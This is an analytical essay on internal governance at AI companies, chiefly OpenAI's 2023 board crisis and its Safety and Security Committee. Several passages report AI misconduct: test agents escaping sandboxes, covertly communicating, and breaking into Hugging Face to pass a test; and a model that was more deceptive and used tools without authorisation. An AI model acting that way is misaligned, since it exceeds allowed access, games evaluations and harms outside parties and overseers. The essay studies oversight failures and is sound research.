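By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Removing Altman required four votes, so the three outsiders could not do it unless Brockman or Sutskever joined them.

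Altman presented the board's power as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, according to a Wired article copied on the blog Ray's Curation (2023).

### Five days in November 2023

Toner later recalled that in October 2023 two executives told directors that they could not trust Altman and did not believe he would change. They supported this with screenshots and documents. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had by some accounts passed much of this material to Sutskever, who sent the board a 52-page memo.

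On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They had told almost nobody except their lawyers.

OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's firing on Friday. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep working at the company. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures that day, including the director of research.

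Altman spent the weekend negotiating his return. The talks failed, according to Tech Monitor (2023), and on Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That day they also repeated that Altman's lack of openness had kept them from supervising the company. Microsoft then offered jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

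Murati, whom the directors had chosen to replace Altman, was by then working to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, and she told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could help "undo this".

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Tech Monitor initially counted 505 signatures. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded more than 650 before noon and 737 by early evening. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed and apologized for his part in the firing.

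On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman did not return to the board until the following March.

### How parties without a vote raised the cost

No investor, employee or business partner could overrule the directors. Each could, however, take away something OpenAI needed.

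The employees could quit, and they had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff could sell their shares to investors. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) reported that the company was approaching a valuation of $88 billion. A collapse would have made the shares almost worthless just before staff could sell them. Toner cited the sale as one reason staff fell in line, along with loyalty to colleagues and belief in the work, but the employees' signatures don't show which of these mattered most.

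Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave believable. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a salary and shares and barely affects the board. The offer removed much of that risk and gave the whole staff the same place to go. The employees openly relied on it, writing that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). A team that moved there could have resumed much of its work, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had gained greater rights to some of its intellectual property in 2023, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). Nadella said that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft.

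Investors had fewer ways to put pressure on the board. Venture capital firms looked into suing, but they had signed papers accepting that the Charter came before their returns, so a lawsuit might well have failed. It could still have taken up the directors' time and money. Thrive Capital led OpenAI's other investors in pressing for Altman's return, and the early investor Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit when Shear had been in the job for less than a day. Meanwhile, customers were asking rival companies about alternatives, and those companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers.

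The directors had wanted to remove Altman and keep OpenAI's staff. By Monday night they seemed to have two options: take him back and have some say over the new board, or keep control of a company with almost no staff while its former employees worked for Microsoft. Even a director who cared only about safety had reason to dislike the second option, because the same people would have gone on building the same systems for a company whose directors answer to shareholders. Brockman had once written that OpenAI's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a passage quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. On that view the directors could in principle have let OpenAI fail, but this would have served its mission only if the work had slowed down or moved to a safer organization.

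Nobody knows how many employees would have left. The Irish Times reported that the directors were at first prepared to find out. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Toner said that people who had seen Altman retaliate against critics were afraid not to support him. But losing even a third of its researchers and engineers could have crippled the company.

### What the directors said they were not told

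Toner gave her first long account in a May 2024 interview, which Transformer reprints in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, he lied to other directors in October 2023 to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favor Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's.

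The complaint about ChatGPT's launch is the least serious. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and its staff did not expect the success it had, so a manager might honestly have thought the launch too minor to raise with the board. The complaint about the Startup Fund is more serious, because the 2019 rules on conflicts of interest worked only if directors disclosed their interests. However, legal ownership of a fund does not always bring profit. The complaint about safety processes is the most serious, because the board was supposed to oversee safety. It is also consistent with the disputed DSB approvals. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that she did not believe Altman's claim of legal clearance to skip a DSB review.

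The directors repeated these main points under oath in 2026, in the Musk lawsuit, which the jury decided on timing alone. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). She attributed the firing to a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

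According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But that structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and by 2023, she said, the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said she had heard that others at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty.

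Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony is partly independent support, because she took no part in the firing and had no decision of her own to justify. But she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not neutral. She also worried about a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men disclosed their interest and did not vote, so the conflict rules worked as written.

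### Altman's defenders and the law firm's review

Murati's testimony partly supports each side. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her. But she also called her concerns "completely management related", said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and recalled pressing the directors for a fuller justification. In a 2022 document that she apparently shared with Altman, she had complained of constant panic and shifting priorities, which sounds more like poor management than a danger to the public.

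Toner replied that Murati had helped cause the firing and then would not tell her team. In Toner's account, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both women may be right about the facts. An executive can report that her boss misleads people and still think dismissing him overnight would wreck the company. But the board depended on the chief executive for information, so his habit of telling people different things was also a problem for its oversight.

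Altman denied being dishonest but did not go through the directors' examples in the published excerpts of his cross-examination. DW reported that he answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people in business. When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman a liar, he replied that he had "heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

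Altman's better defense is the review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of the new board hired on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted within their authority but in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

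Taylor later cited the finding on safety to answer Toner, but it does not contradict her. She claimed that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety, not that they had discovered a dangerous product. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement had accurately stated its reasons, the main one being Altman's lack of candor. This makes it hard to argue that the directors invented the complaint afterwards, though it leaves open whether the complaint was justified.

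"Did not mandate removal" is also a low standard for Altman to meet. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but WilmerHale agreed that the directors had the power to act.

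The review had a conflict of interest. The committee that hired WilmerHale belonged to a board that existed because of Altman's return, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI released a summary and kept the full report private. Outsiders therefore cannot check which of Toner's examples the lawyers examined or what they concluded about them. In a statement quoted by Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". However, the summary includes findings that favor the old board, which a document meant only to clear Altman would probably have left out.

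### Did money defeat the board, or did the board defeat itself?

Many observers concluded that commercial interests will defeat any internal check. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to a powerful investor that was also a supplier and to a workforce OpenAI could not replace. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson when they later argued for regulation.

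The directors failed to keep Altman out, although nobody seriously disputed their legal power to fire him. OpenAI's agreements bound its investors, but no contract could make employees stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Most of those who pushed for Altman's return stood to lose money without him, and they organized within a weekend.

A second interpretation is that the directors were at fault. They explained the firing to the public in one vague sentence and told the staff little more. They appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision, then replaced her two days later, which gave the employees another grievance. They apparently had no plan for Microsoft's response. They also lost the support of Sutskever, whose vote they had needed and who testified that he changed sides to try to save the company. In their letter, the employees complained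 about the process and called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", the Sun Journal reported. If the board had published three documented examples to justify its decision that Friday, with Murati's support, it might have kept enough of the staff on its side to survive.

The directors acted in secret because, Toner said, they were certain that Altman would do everything in his power to stop them if he suspected anything. Detailed examples might also have exposed the executives who had confided in them. Several of the mistakes stemmed partly from the board's design, because directors who learn about a company mainly through its chief executive will find it hard to investigate him without his noticing. The directors could still have explained their decision better after they removed him.

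OpenAI's staff did not turn against Altman when Toner published her examples in 2024, which is modest evidence that a better explanation would not have saved the directors. But many of the company's safety researchers had left by then, and employees may tolerate a chief executive whom they would not have fought to bring back.

The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly and completely. Commercial pressure made those mistakes decisive, since a charity without a share sale or a rich partner eager to hire its staff could have survived a clumsy dismissal. The events of November 2023 do not show, however, that commercial pressure will overcome every internal check. The directors used their most drastic power against a popular founder rather than trying to delay a particular model. A three-month delay would have given employees much less reason to walk out, so the episode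 is weak evidence about whether a board can stop a release.

### The five questions

- **Who appoints it?** The directors chose their own successors by majority vote. In November 2023 they did so under threat of a mass walkout, and Altman and Nadella told D'Angelo that one proposed board "doesn't work", so the chief executive and the largest investor influenced who would oversee them.
- **Who can remove its members?** Formally, only a majority of the other directors. By Toner's account Altman tried to use that route against her a few weeks before the firing. Three directors then left under pressure from people who had no vote.
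- **What is it told?** Mostly what the chief executive passed on. The directors learned of ChatGPT from social media and got their most important evidence only when executives decided to confide in them.
- **What can it stop?** In law, almost anything the company did. In practice it dismissed the chief executive once, for five days, and no public account describes it blocking a product.
- **Who pays for it?** The outside directors held no equity, which protected them better than members of most internal safety bodies. But the nonprofit would own all profits above the caps, so the charity itself stood to gain if the company it supervised became enormously rich.

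## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's new board gave a committee of a few of its members the power to hold back a model until the company has dealt with the model's risks. This power is more limited than the power to dismiss a chief executive. Two state governments later wrote the committee's power into agreements with OpenAI, so the public knows much more about this committee than about the DSB.

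### How the committee began

OpenAI had earlier tried to protect safety work by promising it computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The promise mattered because safety researchers at an AI company compete with product teams for scarce chips.

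Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share of computing power. OpenAI published no figures on how much the team used, so outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping its pledge.

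OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same week, before it had a committee of directors that could have asked for more testing time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed the model's main safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

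OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee at the end of May 2024. Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* adds that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight, also joined. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the board. Altman was therefore judging the processes behind his own launches, and as a director he would also receive the committee's advice.

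He left the committee within months. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release. OpenAI also promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve.

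### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its commercial business. It had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because both supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, during which OpenAI gave up that plan.

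Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Its special shares give it the sole right to appoint the directors of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the right to remove them. It also received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. The arrangement removed the old limits on investors' returns.

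The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the committee's position in most detail:

- It belongs to the Foundation, not to the company, and oversees safety and security in the development of models as well as their release.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the model to go out.
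- Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever information the company's directors receive.

Kolter's committee can object to the rules themselves, as well as check whether staff followed them. This power to go beyond the thresholds is particularly useful because a reviewer who could only check compliance would have to approve a dangerous model that the rules failed to anticipate.

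The approval right is harder to assess because OpenAI has not published the contract. A release might need the committee's consent, or it might go ahead unless the committee objects. A busy part-time committee will stop far fewer models under the second arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September that OpenAI also hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security". For example, launching a month early to beat a competitor is a commercial decision, but it can also remove a month of testing.

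On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than that of an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the two, but it still leaves room for commercial reasoning. A director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead requires revenue. She could then vote for an early release without considering shareholders.

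California can sue OpenAI in San Francisco over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and does not require the committee to publish its decisions. The attorney general's office would have to learn of a breach from the company, an employee or the press.

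### From test results to a release

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. The rules address risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

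A release decision goes through six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has reached a threshold or asks for deeper tests, which may involve outside experts.
3. If the model has reached one, staff describe how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent this and how much risk would remain.
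4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
6. The SSC can review that decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

Like any safety body inside management, the SAG is well informed but has little protection from management. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who regularly asks for long delays may not get a second term. The leaders also choose the chair and can decide without the group. Under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster" and should keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible".

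The SAG also decides whether the framework covers a new model when this is unclear. This would have helped in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, because it makes a named group responsible for the decision and OpenAI records the group's reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, which makes it harder for an executive to misreport them.

The framework gives the committee "visibility" and allows only the full board to reverse the chief executive, but the 2025 agreements let the committee halt a release itself. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had not updated it to reflect the restructuring. The agreements presumably prevail, since OpenAI signed them with a government, but a safety engineer with an urgent objection should not have to work out which document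 applies.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. Violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million each in California. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework omits several commitments in the older one, including OpenAI's strictest promise, to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. The California law on safety frameworks may therefore not oblige OpenAI to keep that promise.

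### The clause about rivals

The April 2025 framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

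A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a rival sells an unguarded model that can plan a cyberattack, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that one instead. OpenAI's refusals would then prevent little harm while annoying security engineers with legitimate questions. But OpenAI would be judging its rival's safeguards from outside, and it would profit from finding them weak. A second poorly guarded model may also add to the damage, for instance by succeeding at attacks that the first can't carry out.

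The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits a race to the bottom between two companies with the same rule. Once OpenAI has lowered its safeguards to just above a careless competitor's, the competitor cannot use its own clause to weaken its safeguards further, because they are already the weaker ones. However, a company with no such rule could lead every other developer to lower its safeguards toward that company's level. The clause would then let companies behave like the teams in the race model without breaking a promise.

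The committee can demand more than the thresholds require, so it could refuse such a reduction. OpenAI has not publicly tested this. It released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the model's safeguards, does not invoke the clause.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

At the start of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman, Nakasone, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Only Kolter did not. The directors who supervised the company for the Foundation were therefore largely supervising themselves.

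The agreements keep Kolter off the company's board so that he has no responsibility for its commercial success. He observes its meetings, so he can hear about a planned launch early without having voted for the budget that depends on it. The drawback is that he can't vote on the choice of chief executive or that person's pay.

The other original committee members vote on both boards. They may approve a sales plan as company directors and then, as committee members, consider delaying the model it relies on. The agreements address this conflict through the mission-only rule and annual training on directors' duties, taught by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

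Six of the ten directors also have business ties to OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. D'Angelo, who sits on the committee, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer and benefits from new models. Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that also buy from OpenAI. A customer might want reliable models more than early ones, so not all of these ties give directors a reason to favor faster releases. But the company's own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

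In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, but would be only an observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a research nonprofit and evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government, but will stay out of all its model evaluations and all matters there involving OpenAI.

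Christiano makes the committee considerably better qualified to question technical reports. He also appears to satisfy a condition that, by late October 2026, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, although California's text refers to a "current" director, which might have meant someone already on the board in 2025. But if the other members are unchanged, three of the five still sit on both boards. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, which gives him useful knowledge of how the company works but may also have left him with loyalties to it.

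The committee also needs staff. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, as "cautiously optimistic" if the committee could hire them. Almost a year later, Calvin helped write the Not For Private Gain review, which found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organization. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. As the committee's parent board, it therefore has the power to correct any lack of staff.

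### Two delays under oath

Kolter told O'Brien in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. In sworn testimony in May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay." He added that requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted the committee when it used its authority.

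The number Kolter gave to a court is the best evidence that the SSC does something. The DSB's record contains only a disputed hint that it withheld approval. Kolter's number also weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had evidence of it imposing its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

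Still, Kolter did not identify the models, and a delay could have lasted two days or two months. The lack of resistance may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were willing to accept.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit software flaws. Some agents escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

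OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed testing, and within days the agents had built another message board and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

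As far as anyone has disclosed, employees and managers made all of these decisions. The leaders who handled the server crash did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen weeks earlier, so the warning probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors either. OpenAI has not said what the committee knew.

The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. But the committee also had authority over development, and it might have helped by requiring OpenAI to run its monitoring software, which checks an agent's reasoning for signs of dangerous behavior, on every test involving tools. OpenAI had not run it on these tests, and later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring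 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, so this safety measure again required chips that OpenAI could use for other work.

The framework also calls for safeguards against misbehaving models in "large-scale internal deployment" once those models reach the High level in cyber capability. It is debatable whether a test counts as deployment, but a committee that hears only about upcoming launches would have had no reason to raise the question.

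The committee's first public role came afterwards. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a detailed account a month later, but it has not explained what the committee's oversight involved or whether the committee asked for anything managers had not already planned.

Outsiders affected how much OpenAI disclosed. Hugging Face went public first, and by 24 July Fortune (2026) was reporting that other AI executives were demanding a full explanation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI's report left out important details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar called the company's answers to his questions insufficient because it had not released the agents' logs.

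### The training pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities gradually. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

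OpenAI announced all this in the company's name and did not mention any decision by the SSC. Managers most likely made the decision, since they run the training program and had an emergency to contain. Outside pressure probably contributed, because the attack was already a public scandal. Hawley's investigation cannot have caused the pause, because it began only after OpenAI had restarted the large run.

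The framework gave OpenAI another reason to slow down. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber capability, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so.

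OpenAI kept some of Astra's training going under stricter controls and paused the rest. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising standards it should already have had. The new security requirements could fairly be read as the missing standards, since the framework doesn't say where OpenAI must write them down. But on that reading, OpenAI wrote the standard and judged that it had met it, all between 7 August and 1 September. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve its safety framework, so approving these standards was an obvious task for the committee. OpenAI has not said whether the committee approved them.

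In late September, OpenAI again stopped training some of its most advanced models after further problems with its agents. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions this only briefly, and OpenAI has not publicly credited the committee with the halt.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

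*Path to Astra* gives OpenAI's reasons for thinking this was safe. In tests of prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident and left tempting targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are substantial improvements by the company's own measurements, but about one in twelve of the trick prompts still worked against the model alone, before OpenAI's other filters.

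The announcement states that "we believe" the remaining risk is low enough, but doesn't identify "we". The framework gave the final decision to Altman or someone he designated. Under the 2025 agreements the committee had its approval right, so unless OpenAI ignored the agreements, the committee must at least have let the release proceed. Nobody has published the committee's reasoning or said whether any member wanted to wait longer.

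### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding jobs without help. But it was more deceptive and sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when this might be unsafe, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*.

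A manager explained this decision, and none of these reports mentions the SSC. The committee may have intervened, or the safety staff may have persuaded Altman before it had to act. General pressure was high at the time, since Altman had just endorsed a call to slow AI development, but no known lawsuit or regulator forced OpenAI to withhold this model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as seemingly unilateral and gives OpenAI credit for it, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

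### What the delays are worth as evidence

The decisions of 2026 are better evidence for internal governance than published principles or the announcement of a new committee, because they cost OpenAI more. Training clusters sat idle, and a product was missing the day before the company's annual developer conference. OpenAI accepted several costly delays for safety in three months, which is evidence against the view that an AI company will never do so.

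One explanation is that these dangers threatened OpenAI itself. The July agents also took over part of the company's research network. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions will drive away paying customers, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix these faults. The decisions are therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle the risk of rare disasters whose victims are mostly strangers. Astra's release is closer to that kind of risk, because hospitals and utilities would suffer if criminals misused the model. OpenAI delayed the release for some weeks, restricted access and then went ahead.

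The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also moderate, because it was an update and OpenAI had other new models to sell. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and it had others on the way.

Crediting the committee is even harder. Managers who expect a veto may test more thoroughly and withdraw weak models themselves, so a strong committee might seldom need to intervene. A committee that accepted whatever managers proposed would leave much the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often the committee asked for a delay, for how long, and whether managers had wanted to release. It could include these figures in its first annual report on progress toward its mission, due around the end of October 2026. The only such figure now public is Kolter's count of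 two, which came out because of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

The record shows only that OpenAI's managers have sometimes put safety ahead of speed, at least after a serious scare, and that the committee has delayed models at least twice. A launch that Altman badly wanted and the committee opposed would be a more important case, but none is public.

### The five questions

- **Who appoints it?** The Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company. Altman is one of them, though he no longer sits on the committee.
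- **Who can remove its members?** Presumably the same board. The attorneys general must hear in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreements do not protect any individual member's seat.
- **What is it told?** Its chair receives what the company's directors receive, and the committee can demand reports from management. It depends on managers to know what is happening, and in July 2026 some of them did not.
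- **What can it stop?** Any release, even one that OpenAI's thresholds allow, and its authority also extends to development. It has formally requested two delays, but OpenAI has not attributed any of the major decisions of summer and autumn 2026 to it.
- **Who pays for it?** The company has to provide staff and resources free of charge, but the committee has no known staff of its own. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI also means that the charity responsible for restraining the company grows richer as the company does.

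## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic uses two arrangements for the work that OpenAI gives to one committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects some of the company's directors but does not review models. Managers apply the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it plans. In principle, directors who answer to the Trust could insist that managers follow the policy even when doing so costs money.

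### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may consider harm to people outside the company, but they aren't accountable to anyone representing those people. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company therefore created a stockholder with no financial interest in the share price.

The Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove certain directors but pay it nothing. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees now choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of one appointment. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but this does not give them a veto.

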